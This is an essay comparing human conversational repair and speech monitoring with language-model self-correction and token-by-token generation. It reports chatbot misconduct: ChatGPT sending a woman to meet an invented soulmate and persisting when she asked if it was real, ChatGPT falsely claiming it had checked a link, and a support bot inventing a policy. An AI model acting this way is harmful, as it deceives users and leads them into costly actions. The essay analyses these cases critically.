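# Can revising a reply replace thinking before speaking? Human repair and language-model self-correction

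## Planning, revising and the moment a reply is delivered

People often swap a word halfway through a sentence, rephrase when a listener looks blank, or take a remark back the next day. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday interaction, call these practices repair. The term covers any handling of trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, whether or not anyone made an error. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can similarly rewrite a draft, break off and start again, or apologise and give a new answer. If such revision works well enough, thinking before speaking might be unnecessary.

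Bond (2026) reports in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* that Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, went to a beach near Santa Barbara in April 2025 to meet a soulmate. ChatGPT had given her the date, the place and a description of the woman's clothes. Nobody came. Small walked back to her car after sunset and asked the chatbot what had happened. It replied that if it had led her to expect something in real life, "that's actually not true. I'm sorry for that."

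The correction was true and polite, but it came after the drive and the cold wait, and Small read it sobbing in her car. The same two sentences a day earlier might well have kept her at home. The chatbot soon returned to its earlier persona and told her that the soulmate was not ready yet, and four weeks later she went to a second meeting.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A small program around the model draws one of them by weighted lottery, adds it to the reply and feeds the lengthened text back in. The loop, which Sloan, in *Winter Garden*, sets out in a few lines of pseudocode, runs until the draw produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. For a prompt $x$ and reply tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the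 whole reply is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, and no step in the generation loop deletes a token. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) call this a limitation of text generation almost by definition: "there is no taking back tokens that have been generated".

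A bad token therefore becomes part of the input from which the model computes the next one. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, isolated this effect with a simple task in which a model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). An error at one position doesn't change the correct answer at the next. Yet when the researchers planted errors in a model's earlier output and let it continue, it became more likely to get the next letter wrong. Fixing earlier errors helped, but by less than planting them hurt. Across the wider set of tasks, when 15% of the earlier items in an output were wrong, what followed was right only about half the time. That figure is a correlation, and hard problems produce errors both early and late, so the DNA edits are better evidence that the earlier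 text itself causes some of the later errors.

The effect also occurs across turns of a conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and forged the record of their earlier answers, making a chosen share of them wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that generated reasoning text before each answer remained as accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that this reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors did not affect it.

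A model can still look ahead. After the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, the next word should be "an" only because "accountant" follows it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether models in the Qwen-3 family plan in this way. They counted something as planning only if the model had an internal representation of a later word that both caused it to produce that word and shaped the words leading up to it. They found features representing "accountant" that pushed the model towards "an". Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them corrected many of its errors. Of the five model sizes they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. The models also planned only a short way ahead. Given the first line of a couplet, they often represented a rhyming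 word early but seldom built the second line towards it. Earlier work that Hanna and Ameisen cite found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did build the line towards its rhyme, so writing token by token does not in itself limit a model to short-range planning.

Forethought here means deciding what to say, to whom, and whether to say it at all, before producing the words the recipient will get. That involves more than choosing one word, such as "an". A model might plan this way in its internal activity or in hidden reasoning, which is text it generates before the answer and leaves out of the delivered reply. Revision means changing a version that already exists. Rewriting a draft that nobody else saw is therefore revision, even though the recipient could not tell the result from a reply that was well planned from the start.

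### When the words arrive

Delivery is the moment when words reach a reader or listener, or when an action takes effect outside the model. People deliver spoken words almost as soon as they form them, but they can keep a letter for a week before sending it. Whoever runs a language model can choose when its output is delivered. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming API responses*, the company's API produces held-back output by default, meaning that it generates the entire output before sending any of it. Developers can change one setting to stream the output instead, which sends text while the model is still writing the rest. The model and its tokens can be identical in both cases.

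Streaming lets the reader start sooner, but it shows part of a reply before the whole can be checked. OpenAI warns that partial text is harder to moderate, and its moderation scores arrive only after the full output is generated. Actions leave even less room for correction. When a model working as an agent sends an email or deletes a file, the action is delivered at that moment, whether or not anyone is watching the screen.

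Revision can therefore come at three different times.

A model can draft a reply, criticise it and rewrite it before delivery, much as a person can catch a word in inner speech, so the recipient never sees the faulty version. This delays the reply and uses computing time.

When a reply is corrected partway through delivery, the recipient has already received some of the faulty text and sees the correction happen. People make most of the fixes to their own speech at this stage. Futurism reported several ChatGPT replies that also changed partway through, after users asked for a seahorse emoji, which does not exist. In one, the chatbot introduced the official seahorse, printed a unicorn, added "oops, no wait, that's unicorn", and then offered a dragon. A separate program can also interrupt a reply. Anthropic runs classifiers that check the text its Claude models stream for policy violations.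 When a classifier intervenes, the reply ends with a refusal code, but the recipient has already received the text sent before it.

After delivery, the recipient has read the whole reply and may have believed it, repeated it or acted on it. Small's apology in the car came at this stage.

Whether a revision comes before or after the reader sees the text depends on how the output is delivered as well as on the technique. Some models can emit a special token that marks their text so far as discarded. If the output is held back until it is finished, the reader never learns that this happened, but if it is streamed, the reader has already seen the discarded text.

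### Two ways for a correction to succeed

A correction is socially adequate when the people involved can accept it and carry on without lasting offence or lost standing. It is epistemically adequate when the recipient ends up believing what a sound first reply would have led them to believe. A correction that meets one standard often meets the other, so it is easy to mistake a gracious apology for a successful correction.

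Erdal's (2025) thesis on how users hold chatbots to account, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, analyses a conversation in which a user asked ChatGPT for the driver page for an Acer laptop. ChatGPT gave a wrong link, apologised, and gave another wrong link. The user complained in the words that became the thesis's title, and the chatbot apologised again, adding that the link might have changed "since I last checked". As Erdal points out, it had never checked anything, and it had no way of knowing why it had produced the earlier address. This user was already out of patience, but people often accept such apologies from shop assistants. A customer who accepted this one would leave on good terms, believing that the link had once been right and that somebody had checked it.

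Small's second meeting had the opposite result. ChatGPT had told her to be at a Los Angeles bookstore at 3:14 p.m. on May 24, and again nobody came. When she confronted it, the chatbot admitted that it had misled her twice and said it was perhaps "just the voice that betrayed you". This time she gave up the belief and reread the conversations to work out how they had taken that turn. An honest reply in April would have left her in roughly the same position, but now she was also hurt and angry, and she took the episode to her therapist. The admission alone cannot explain why she changed her mind, since a similar one at the beach had not changed it. The second failed meeting was presumably a large part of the reason.

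### The argument for substitution

Someone who thinks that revision can replace forethought has to hold that the recipient ends up no worse off than if the model had thought first. That takes three premises:

1. Once the words exist, the model, a separate checker or a reader can notice a fault in them at least as reliably as the model could have foreseen it.
2. Noticing the fault leads to a better version, and the habit of checking does not spoil replies that were sound.
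3. The correction comes in time and cancels what the faulty version did.

Noticing, improving and cancelling must all succeed for a revision to remove a fault, so moderate weaknesses at each step add up. Suppose that a model writes a hundred replies, ten of them faulty, and that each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. About 7.3 of the ten faults disappear (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). If checking also ruins one in twenty of the ninety sound replies, it adds 4.5 new faults, leaving 7.2 bad replies instead of the original ten. These numbers are invented, but whenever most replies are sound to begin with, even a low rate of false alarms can offset much of the gain.

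Noticing a problem may be easier than foreseeing it, because a checker can inspect a finished sentence, whereas a planner has to allow for every way a conversation might go. Zhang and colleagues make a version of this argument for safety. Users can disguise a harmful request in endless ways, such as encoding it or writing it in a language that safety training neglected, so it may be easier to recognise a harmful answer once part of it has been written than to prevent every one.

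The claim would be false if making an error also made it harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives reason to think this may happen. The study compares a model's probability for each candidate token, $p_M$, with that of a stronger reference model, $p_O$, and tracks the disagreement $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$. When a model begins to fabricate, its uncertainty about the next token and the spread of $\delta$ across candidates both jump. The uncertainty then halves within a single token, while the spread takes three to five tokens to halve. The model can compute only the uncertainty from its own probabilities, so the signal available to it fades while its disagreement with the reference model persists. One fabrication also makes another more likely. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, and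 in the 8-billion-parameter model it was 1.71 times as likely. Semantic entropy, a detector that samples several answers and measures how far their meanings diverge, gave scores about 30% lower on these later fabrications than on the ones that began a run, so detectors of this kind work best at the start of a run. A checker that looks the claims up elsewhere avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model's own confidence.

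A reply can also be well written and still be a mistake to send. A message about a bench overlooking the sea may be fine as prose, but it was wrong to send it to someone who would go there. Small rightly suspected the chatbot's story and says she repeatedly asked whether it was real. She says it never backed down, even though all its words were available for it to inspect.

The claim about improvement fails if revision replaces one fault with another, as happened with the Acer links and the seahorse, or if checking leads to needless changes. Zhang and colleagues report false positives of this sort, in which their model discarded a safe opening. These mainly slowed the reply, but a needless change to a correct answer would do more harm.

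Cancellation can fail because the recipient has already acted, and no later message could restore the evening Small had lost. It can also fail because the original message has reached more people than the correction. A support bot for Cursor, a code editor, invented a policy against using the program on several machines. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote publicly that there was no such policy, but according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, the invention had circulated on Hacker News and Reddit before the correction reached users. Cancellation can also fail inside the model, because an apology is added to the conversation without removing anything. Anthropic tells developers whose stream has ended in a refusal to reset the conversation's context before they continue. Small's conversation was not reset. Weeks of text in the soulmate persona remained in it when the chatbot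 apologised, and its next output continued in that persona.

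## How people repair their own talk

People fix what they and others say many times an hour, usually delaying the conversation by no more than a few seconds. The most detailed description of this comes from conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that grew out of Harvey Sacks's work in the 1960s, some of it on calls to a suicide prevention centre. Sociologists had mostly used talk as evidence about other social processes, but Sacks, according to the encyclopedia article *Conversation Analysis*, came to recognise "that the talk itself was the action". Conversation analysts transcribe recordings in great detail, down to broken-off sounds and tenths of a second of silence. To find out how a listener took a remark, they look at what the listener did next. The method therefore gives good evidence about what people show one another, but much less about what they privately think or later remember.

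### Repair without mistakes

In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks set out the scheme that most later work builds on. They chose the word "repair" because "correction" suggests replacing a mistake with the right thing, and many of their examples did not fit that description. A woman talking about a schoolmate had said nothing wrong, but she stopped because she couldn't remember the girl's name and searched for it aloud until she came up with "Karen". A man changed "the bell r-" to "the doorbell rang", though "the bell rang" would have been fine. People also sometimes let real mistakes pass without comment. When an Avon saleswoman described a perfume as "the newest fragrances", her customer just said "uh huh".

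Sacks and Schegloff (2025) wrote that "All talk is repairable" in *The Local Repair System in Conversation*, an outline they had drafted by about 1972. They thought that a theory of repair needed no theory of error, since repair can occur without error and error without repair. The number of repairs in a conversation is therefore a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

Schegloff and colleagues also separated starting a repair, by pointing to the trouble source (the stretch of talk that needs attention), from completing it. The original speaker or someone else can do either step, and Schegloff and colleagues found all four combinations in their recordings.

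| Who starts the repair | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | Vic breaks off "the ma-" and says "the husband" instead. |
| Someone else | The speaker | Dan says that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes his answer to "Well he was." |
| The speaker | Someone else | One speaker can't think of a Mr Watts's first name, and the other supplies "Dan Watts". |
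| Someone else | Someone else | One speaker says that a group was "just playing around", and the other changes this to "fooling around". |

An attempt can also fail. One speaker restarted a question several times ("whether you- whether you- who you sent-"), swore, and told the other person, "I'm having the worst trouble talking." Such failures seem to be rare. Schegloff and colleagues write in a footnote that "in the vast majority of cases repair is successful and quick", though they give no counts. Success here means that the attempt produced a solution and the talk could go on, not that anyone checked the facts. Dan gave a new answer after Roger's question, but it could have been wrong, because Al might have been in the next room.

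### Where a repair can start

A turn is one person's stretch of talk before someone else takes over. Schegloff and colleagues found that nearly all repairs start at one of four places within three turns, counting the turn that contains the trouble source.

Most repairs start in the same turn as the problem they address. For example, a girl named Naomi asked, "But could we- could I stay up?" (spelling standardized). She cut herself off, changed "we" to "I" and finished the question before anyone could reply. A cut-off like hers, a stretched sound or an "uh" signals to listeners that the next words may not simply continue the last ones.

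The speaker gets another chance to correct an error in the short gap after the turn could have ended. One speaker said that a store had terra cotta floors, paused, and, before anyone else spoke, added, "Not terra cotta. Terrazzo."

The listener can prompt a repair in the next turn. A teenager complained that someone had stopped him "from selling cigarettes" for the first time that morning. After one second of silence, another asked, "From selling cigarettes?" The first replied, "From buying cigarettes."

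If the listener doesn't point out a problem, the speaker can still fix it in the third turn. For example, Hannah told Bea that a man was going to make "his own paintings". Bea said "Mm hm", and Hannah continued, "or I mean his own frames."

Listeners can start a repair in several ways, some of which locate the trouble more precisely than others. "Huh?" signals only that something went wrong. "Who?" or "where?" narrows the trouble to a person or a place. Repeating part of the sentence identifies the problem words, and "You mean...?" offers an interpretation that the speaker can accept or reject. If one attempt fails, people tend to try a more precise one. For example, a listener trying to find out where somebody's cousin taught asked "Where", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?"

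In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse and colleagues (2015) compared informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families. Listeners started a repair about once every 1.4 minutes on average. If two people each spoke half the time, each would be asked for a repair every few minutes. The total rate must be much higher, since speakers start most repairs themselves. The languages also shared the same basic types of request, from the open "huh?" to an offered interpretation, and people tended to use the most specific one they could.

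### What "preference" means

In their 1977 paper on the preference for self-correction in conversation, Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" to mean a feature of how turns and sequences are organised. They say explicitly that they don't mean what people want, such as to fix their own mistakes and avoid embarrassing others. A preference in their sense would hold even if everyone in the conversation enjoyed correcting people.

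Speakers usually repair their own talk before listeners do, partly because of timing. They have two opportunities before anyone else's turn begins, one during their own turn and one just after it. They usually take one of these and succeed, so there is often nothing left to fix by the time a listener could step in.

Listeners also wait before pointing out a problem. In one recording of three children playing water tag, Steven, who was "it", counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan waited until he reached ten before asking, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Listeners often wait slightly longer than this, leaving a silence in which the speaker can notice the problem. They may sometimes need the time to work out what went wrong, but Susan had heard the wrong number several words earlier and still let Steven finish. The ordinary rules of turn-taking don't explain the silence well either. Schegloff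 and colleagues point out that people often begin a normal reply just before the previous turn ends, but rarely do this when starting a repair.

When listeners do step in, they mostly point out the problem and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the answer. Susan never told Steven that the number was "seven". He repeated his mistake and got it right only after a third child asked, "Eleven?" In another conversation, a speaker gave the time as three o'clock, the listener replied, "I thought it was earlier", and the speaker said, "Oh, two. Sorry."

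People do correct other speakers, but they tend to soften the correction. When a woman called single beds "awfully thin" to sleep on, her friend asked, "You mean narrow?" Schegloff and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, which is what the next turn is for. A listener who corrects the speaker instead therefore seems to be doing more than clearing up a problem, and speakers often treat the correction as disagreement. Schegloff and colleagues suggest that people seem to correct children, and perhaps other learners, more freely, but they acknowledge that they base this on only passing observation and a few tapes.

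This arrangement makes a listener's silence about an error hard to interpret. Jefferson, in *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, describes listeners who could have recognized that a statement was wrong but accepted it anyway, with something like "mm hm". When the speaker then corrected the statement unprompted, the listener gave the same response again. Jefferson suggests that the listener may be playing down the error by repeating the response. A speaker who relies on listeners to catch mistakes will therefore hear about only some of the mistakes those listeners notice.

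### When the reply reveals a misunderstanding

Hannah noticed without Bea's help that she had said "paintings" instead of "frames"; Bea had said "Mm hm". At other times the speaker notices a problem only when the listener's reply shows a misunderstanding. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) gives an example from a civil defence headquarters. Annie, the press officer, asked the chief engineer which ones were closed and which were open. "Most of them," he said, and began pointing: "This, this, this." Annie replied, "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads." The engineer said "Oh!", paused for eight seconds, and began to name roads.

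Schegloff calls this third position repair because Annie's repair came third, after her question and the mistaken answer. The speaker often begins with "no", then rejects the mistaken interpretation ("I don't mean the shelters") and supplies the intended one ("I mean the roads"). If the listener took the original remark as a complaint and apologised, the speaker may first accept the apology, as in "No, that's okay, I mean...". Once the speaker has restated the question, the listener can answer again, and the new answer replaces the old one. The engineer's second answer is also better evidence that the repair worked than "okay" would have been, because he could hardly have started naming roads without understanding what Annie meant.

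Sometimes the listener realises, one step later still, that their earlier answer rested on a misunderstanding. At a research institute, a visitor named Marty asked Loes, who kept the supplies, "do you have a calendar". She said yes and reached for the one on her desk. When he asked for one that hangs on the wall, she said, "Oh, you want one." She had thought he wanted to look up a date. Schegloff found only a handful of these fourth position repairs and warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. He takes their rarity as a sign that the repair system is efficient, since people notice most troubles earlier.

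He calls these two positions the last defence of "intersubjectivity", by which he means the participants' shared grasp of what they are talking about. After that, conversation has no regular place for catching a misunderstanding, though people can still discover one later if the subject comes up again.

The defence depends on the reply, because every ordinary answer also shows how the person answering understood the previous turn. Annie could correct the engineer only because he had pointed at shelters. If he had just said "thanks", she would not have known how he had understood her. A polite acceptance of ChatGPT's excuse about the Acer link would likewise have given no sign of the false belief behind it.

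Speakers also let misunderstandings pass even when they notice them. On the phone to her sister Ann, Betty remarked that Ann's husband, Bud, hadn't gone golfing, then. Ann thought Betty meant her, and complained that she couldn't go out in a boat for a long time. Betty could have said "No, I mean Bud". Instead she sympathised, then asked whether Bud wasn't playing golf, as though the question were new. She got her answer without embarrassing Ann, because she never told her that anything had gone wrong. Schegloff notes, however, that a speaker who does not object can seem to have endorsed the wrong interpretation.

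### Repair in the middle of a sentence

Most repairs interrupt a sentence. Schegloff (1979), in *The Relevance of Repair to Syntax-for-Conversation*, argues that this follows from how people take turns. The answer to a question or an invitation belongs in the next turn. If the listener has to use that turn to ask "What?", the answer is delayed, so it is better for the speaker to fix any problem first. But someone else may start talking as soon as the sentence sounds complete, so the speaker can only be sure of having time for a repair before then. Interrupting the sentence makes it less tidy, but in conversation that matters less than getting a prompt answer.

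These interruptions can change the grammar of the sentence as well as the words. A woman who began "Tell me, uh what-" finished with "d'you need a hot sauce?", turning an open question into one that needed only a yes or no. Another began a question about a film but finished with a statement about it. Schegloff found that repairs were particularly common in the first sentence on a new topic, at or near the word that introduces the topic. Since almost any sentence could introduce a topic, he concluded that a grammar of conversation has to allow for repair in every sentence.

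Speakers evidently start many sentences before they have settled how to finish them. This gives some support to the idea that revision can partly replace forethought. When Naomi changed "could we" to "could I", her listeners heard the question she wanted to ask after a delay of a fraction of a second.

But they also heard "could we". Linguists sometimes describe such changes as editing, and Schegloff warns that this can mislead, because listeners may respond to words the speaker has edited out. In one example, a student began to ask when her friend's class was, broke off, and said instead that there was one day when the friend had only one course. The friend replied, "Monday and Wednesday's". Schegloff takes this as an answer to the abandoned "when", but the example is not conclusive, because naming the days would also be a natural response to the reworded remark.

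His other case is stronger. Mark had phoned to complain that he wasn't invited to a party Bob was helping to plan. Towards the end of the call, Bob offered a thousand pardons "for your- the oversight". Mark replied that he didn't feel like he was, then couldn't find the word, and Bob immediately supplied "rebuffed?" Schegloff argues that Bob had been about to say something similar after "your" but chose the milder "oversight" instead, and that Mark guessed the meaning of the missing word closely enough to deny it. Mark's denial is hard to explain as a response to "oversight", which doesn't name a feeling.

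### The word the defendant did not say

A speaker can even produce this effect without saying any part of the abandoned word. *Error correction as an interactional resource* (Jefferson, 1974) describes how speakers show that they are correcting an error they "almost, but did not, produce". In her best-known example, as quoted in *Repairs in Conversation* (Williams, 1984), a defendant in court said, "I told that to thuh--uh--officer."

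The clue is the pronunciation of "the". English speakers ordinarily say "thuh" before a consonant and "thee" before a vowel, so a speaker who had planned to say "officer" would be expected to say "thee officer". "Thuh" suggests that the speaker was about to say a word beginning with a consonant. The speaker then stops at "uh" and switches to "officer", and Jefferson concludes that the abandoned word was "cop".

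Jefferson was interested in what such a near miss does socially. She distinguishes errors of production, which are failures to speak grammatically and coherently, from interactional errors, which are failures to speak suitably for the people present and the occasion. "Cop" would have been correct English and easily understood, but it would have been an interactional error because it suits friends in a bar better than a judge. By starting to say "cop" and switching to "officer", the defendant could come across as someone who normally talks about cops but knows how to address a court. Saying "officer" without a hitch would have conveyed only respect, and saying "cop" might have earned a rebuke. Jefferson describes the self-correction, in a phrase that Williams quotes, as producing "just enough error to convey one's habitual terminology" while giving the listener nothing to complain about.

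Inferring a social identity from a vowel has some weak points. "Thuh" narrows the missing word to one that begins with a consonant, but "policeman" begins with one too. To settle on "cop", a listener also has to know what people call the police and which of those names a courtroom discourages. Some English speakers also habitually say "thuh" before vowels. Jefferson argues that listeners have systematic ways of working out what the error would have been, which shows what the judge could have heard but not whether the judge heard it.

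It is also uncertain whether speakers do this on purpose. Schegloff, in his much later *some other uhms*, says Jefferson had "compelling grounds" for treating "uh" as a planned element of talk and not merely a stumble. Williams denies that her own examples show planned or conscious behaviour. An accidental "thuh" sounds the same as a deliberate one, so the effect on a listener is the same either way.

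Williams looked for similar effects in simulated negotiations, in which two teams had to agree on six issues. From eight hours of talk, she collected 78 repairs in which speakers added or replaced material within a turn, then set aside 12 that were word searches or changes of number. Fifty-nine of the remaining 66 made the statement stronger or weaker, changed whom it was about, or did both. One negotiator began by telling the other team what it had to do and ended by asking whether it would do it: "You've got to send it to your--you gonna send it to your IGT?" (The IGT was the group that gave each team its instructions.) Another began "we don't give a" and finished with "it doesn't matter to us". A third changed "He's gonna accept" to "he's gonna want".

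In each case, the other team could hear a position that the speaker never fully took. Someone who starts with a demand and switches to a question has shown that they are willing to make demands, but can still say it was only a question. Williams thinks listeners have access to both messages unless they block out the first. Her evidence is the wording and what she knew from the simulation about each player's goals. This shows that the first version was available to the other team, but not how much significance they gave it.

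A repair can change which words a speaker is answerable for and which version the conversation continues from. The court had "officer" to respond to, and if anyone had objected to "cop", the defendant could have truthfully replied that he never said it. But the listeners could still recognise the abandoned word, and in Jefferson's example the whole social effect depends on their doing so. If the defendant had caught "cop" in inner speech and said "thee officer", there would have been nothing to recognise. How long listeners remember a replaced word is a separate question that needs memory experiments.

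### Repair and offence

In *Conversational repair and human understanding*, Hayashi, Raymond and Sidnell compare repair with what the sociologist Erving Goffman called remedial work, which people do after an offence. Someone who has stepped on a stranger's foot, for instance, may apologise or explain. Goffman thought that in such small matters people care less about establishing who was to blame than about getting "traffic moving again", and that everyone involved may be ready to take the blame. Remedial work is meant to make acceptable something that looked offensive. People can do this without clarifying what they said, and vice versa.

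The two sometimes overlap. People say "I'm sorry?" when they have misheard, taking responsibility for the interruption. A request for repair can also give offence when the listener doesn't need it. Hayashi and colleagues recount an experiment in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel told his students to keep asking friends and relatives to clarify ordinary remarks. One student's husband, watching television, said he was tired. She asked whether he was tired physically, mentally or just bored, then whether he meant his muscles or his bones. A few questions later he told her to drop dead. Her questions had the form of normal requests for repair, but he was sure she understood him.

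When a slip might reveal something unpleasant about the speaker, people often do more than correct it. Galina Bolden and her colleagues call this over-exposed self-correction. Rutgers University's *Over Exposed Self-Correction Helps Speakers Manage their Self Image as "Good Citizens"* describes their collection of more than 120 cases, in which speakers repeated the wrong word, apologised for it, laughed at it or tried to account for it. Former US president George W. Bush did several of these things in a speech condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He called it a "brutal invasion of Iraq", then immediately said, "I mean of Ukraine." Bush had ordered the US invasion of Iraq. He laughed, quietly repeated "Iraq" and, after the audience laughed too, added his age, "seventy-five".

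"I mean of Ukraine" was enough to make clear to everyone in the hall which invasion Bush was condemning. The laughter and the mention of his age dealt with what people might conclude about him from the slip. Bolden's interpretation is that Bush blamed his age because speakers would rather seem incompetent than morally suspect. Her team studied what speakers do after such a slip, but didn't measure whether the audience thinks better of them afterwards. The extra effort at least suggests that speakers don't expect a plain correction to be enough.

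The quick success that Schegloff and colleagues describe therefore concerns trouble in understanding. It is good evidence that people can do without perfect sentences when a listener is present, answers within seconds and has not yet acted on what they said. The engineer who mistook roads for shelters lost a few seconds and then gave Annie what she needed. If he had sent a driver down a closed road before she corrected him, her correction would still have fixed his misunderstanding, but the driver would already have been on the road.

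## Planning and silent checking in human speech

Every repair described so far left an audible trace, if only a "thuh" before "officer". People also seem to correct themselves before making any sound. If much ordinary planning works this way, people think before speaking partly by drafting and revising.

Psycholinguists, who study the mental processes behind speaking and understanding, can't observe an inner draft directly. They infer what happened to it from slips, hesitations and delays of a fraction of a second.

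### The perceptual loop

*Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983) set out the account that most later work either builds on or disputes. It divides speaking into stages. The speaker first constructs a message, which is the content to express next, before it is put into words. A process called formulation then finds the words, arranges them grammatically and works out how they sound. This produces a plan for pronunciation, which Levelt equates with inner speech, the voice people hear in their heads. Articulation turns the plan into audible speech.

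Speakers check their own speech with the same abilities they use to understand other people. They work out the structure and meaning of both their inner speech and their audible speech. A monitor compares what they find with what they meant to say and with general standards such as grammar and loudness. When something doesn't match, the speaker can stop and formulate something else. For example, someone who means blue but retrieves the word "red" may catch the error in inner speech and replace the word before anyone hears it. If they miss it there, they may still catch it when they hear themselves say it. Levelt called this a perceptual loop because speech returns to the speaker through perception.

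Levelt gave two main reasons for thinking that people check their own speech with the system they use to understand others, rather than with a separate error detector at each stage of production. People can already spot errors in other people's speech, so a second set of detectors would be redundant. Speakers also seem unable to observe themselves retrieving a word or building a phrase, although they know what they intend and can hear what they are about to say. In a later paper, *Spontaneous Self-Repairs in Speech*, Levelt added that people can also inspect the message itself and may replace it before putting it into words.

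The loop mainly checks whether the words match what the speaker meant to say. If someone wrongly believes that a shop opens on Sundays and says so clearly, the loop finds no error, because they said what they meant.

### What speakers caught and what they missed

Levelt's evidence came from 53 Dutch-speaking adults. Each described 53 patterns of coloured dots joined by lines, well enough for someone to draw them from a tape recording. The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs, or about one for every three descriptions, though some people made far more than others.

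| What the speaker did | Repairs | Example, translated from Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed an error | 399 (42%) | "Straight on red, or sorry, straight on black" |
| Made a correct phrase more appropriate | 290 (30%) | "a blue spot, a blue disc" |
| Hesitated or repeated words without changing anything (a "covert" repair) | 236 (25%) | "Then right, uh, grey" |
| Replaced the message with a different one | 10 (1%) | "We go straight on or... We come in via red" |

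The other 24 were too confused to classify. In almost a third of the repairs, the speaker had said nothing false. One person began with "in the middle", apparently realised that this could mean the middle of the pattern or of the page, and added "of the paper".

Levelt adds that people never repair roughly half of their speech errors. When his speakers named colours wrongly, they corrected 218 of the names and left 254 uncorrected, a detection rate of 46%. The rate was 57% for colour names at the end of a phrase and about 15% for those furthest from the end. Levelt explains this by saying that attention moves back and forth between working out what to say and checking what has been worded, and that the end of a phrase is a natural moment to check.

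Correction rates are somewhat higher in other collections. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) cites analyses of a much older set of slips in which speakers corrected 50–63% of wrong words and 70–80% of sound errors. It also cites experiments in which people detected more errors in someone else's speech than in their own.

These numbers are relevant to the premise that people can notice a fault at least as reliably as they could have foreseen it. Levelt's speakers knew their colours and had just been looking at the dot they were naming, yet they missed more than half of their wrong colour names. They were also speaking to a tape recorder, so no listener could prompt them by asking "Red?"

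### When speakers stop

Levelt proposed a main interruption rule, under which speakers stop as soon as they detect trouble, wherever they are in the sentence. His recordings contain many breaks in awkward places. One speaker got as far as "to the ye-" before changing "yellow" to "orange". Of 172 interruptions inside a word, 67 left a fragment that could not be a Dutch word.

In about a quarter of the repairs, however, the speaker carried on for at least a syllable after the faulty word. Levelt concluded that these speakers stopped late because they noticed the fault late. If they had noticed it at once and finished the phrase anyway, late stops should have fallen at the ends of phrases more often than immediate stops did, but only 66% of late stops completed a phrase, compared with 74% of immediate ones.

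Levelt found one exception to his rule. Speakers broke off inside the faulty word in 23% of error repairs, but in only 7% of repairs to words that were merely inappropriate. His explanation is that speakers who cut a word short signal to the listener that the word is wrong. "Spot" is a true description of a disc, so a speaker who wants the more precise word tends to finish "spot" and then add "disc".

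Timing data from everyday speech provided further evidence against the rule. Blackmer and Mitton (1991), in *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, measured 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many callers began the correction sooner after breaking off than any existing model predicted. Under Levelt's rule, all stages of production halt together when the speaker detects a problem, so there should be a pause while the speaker plans the replacement. A caller who stops and corrects the word with no pause must have prepared the correction while still talking. Gauvin and Hartsuiker cite later experiments suggesting that speakers sometimes delay stopping until they have a replacement ready. If that is right, people sometimes keep saying words they already know are wrong.

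### How often the inner check comes in time

There is good evidence that people can inspect words before saying them. Some speakers cut off a wrong word almost as soon as they start it, as when someone who has begun to say "vertical" says "v- horizontal". Gauvin and Hartsuiker estimate that hearing an error, recognising it and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds, so these speakers must have detected the problem before they heard it. People also notice slips when they recite tongue-twisters silently. Dell and Oppenheim (2012) describe such slips of the "tongue" in inner speech in *Insights for speech production planning from errors in inner speech*.

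*Detecting self-produced speech errors before and after articulation* describes an experiment by Wheeldon and Levelt that tested silent checking without relying on speech errors. Participants heard English words, silently translated them into Dutch and checked the translations for a particular sound. They took longer when the sound came in the second syllable, as if they were scanning the unspoken word from beginning to end. The difference was the same when they counted aloud during the task, so they were not simply mouthing the word and listening to it.

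Speakers who notice a slip in inner speech may still say it aloud. In *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, Nooteboom and Quené had Dutch students say four-word tongue-twisters such as "water rapper roeper wallen" as fast as they could, three times from a screen and three times from memory. In two experiments, with 27 and 30 speakers, they measured the time from the start of each repaired error to when the speaker broke off.

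Nooteboom and Quené reasoned that once a speaker detects a slip in inner speech, the process that starts the word races the one that stops it. If the stop comes first, nobody hears an error and there is nothing to measure. If this happened often, the recorded times would look like the right-hand part of a larger distribution cut off at zero. Instead, the distribution was nearly complete. Average times were between 160 and 195 milliseconds, depending on the experiment and the position of the error, and very few times were close to zero. The stop therefore nearly always came after the word had begun, and they concluded that covert repairs of sound errors are rare, if they happen at all. In *Testing a Theory of Repairing Segmental Speech Errors*, they give "b..good beer" as the usual outcome, in which the speaker detects the wrong sound in inner speech but too late to keep the "b" from coming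 out.

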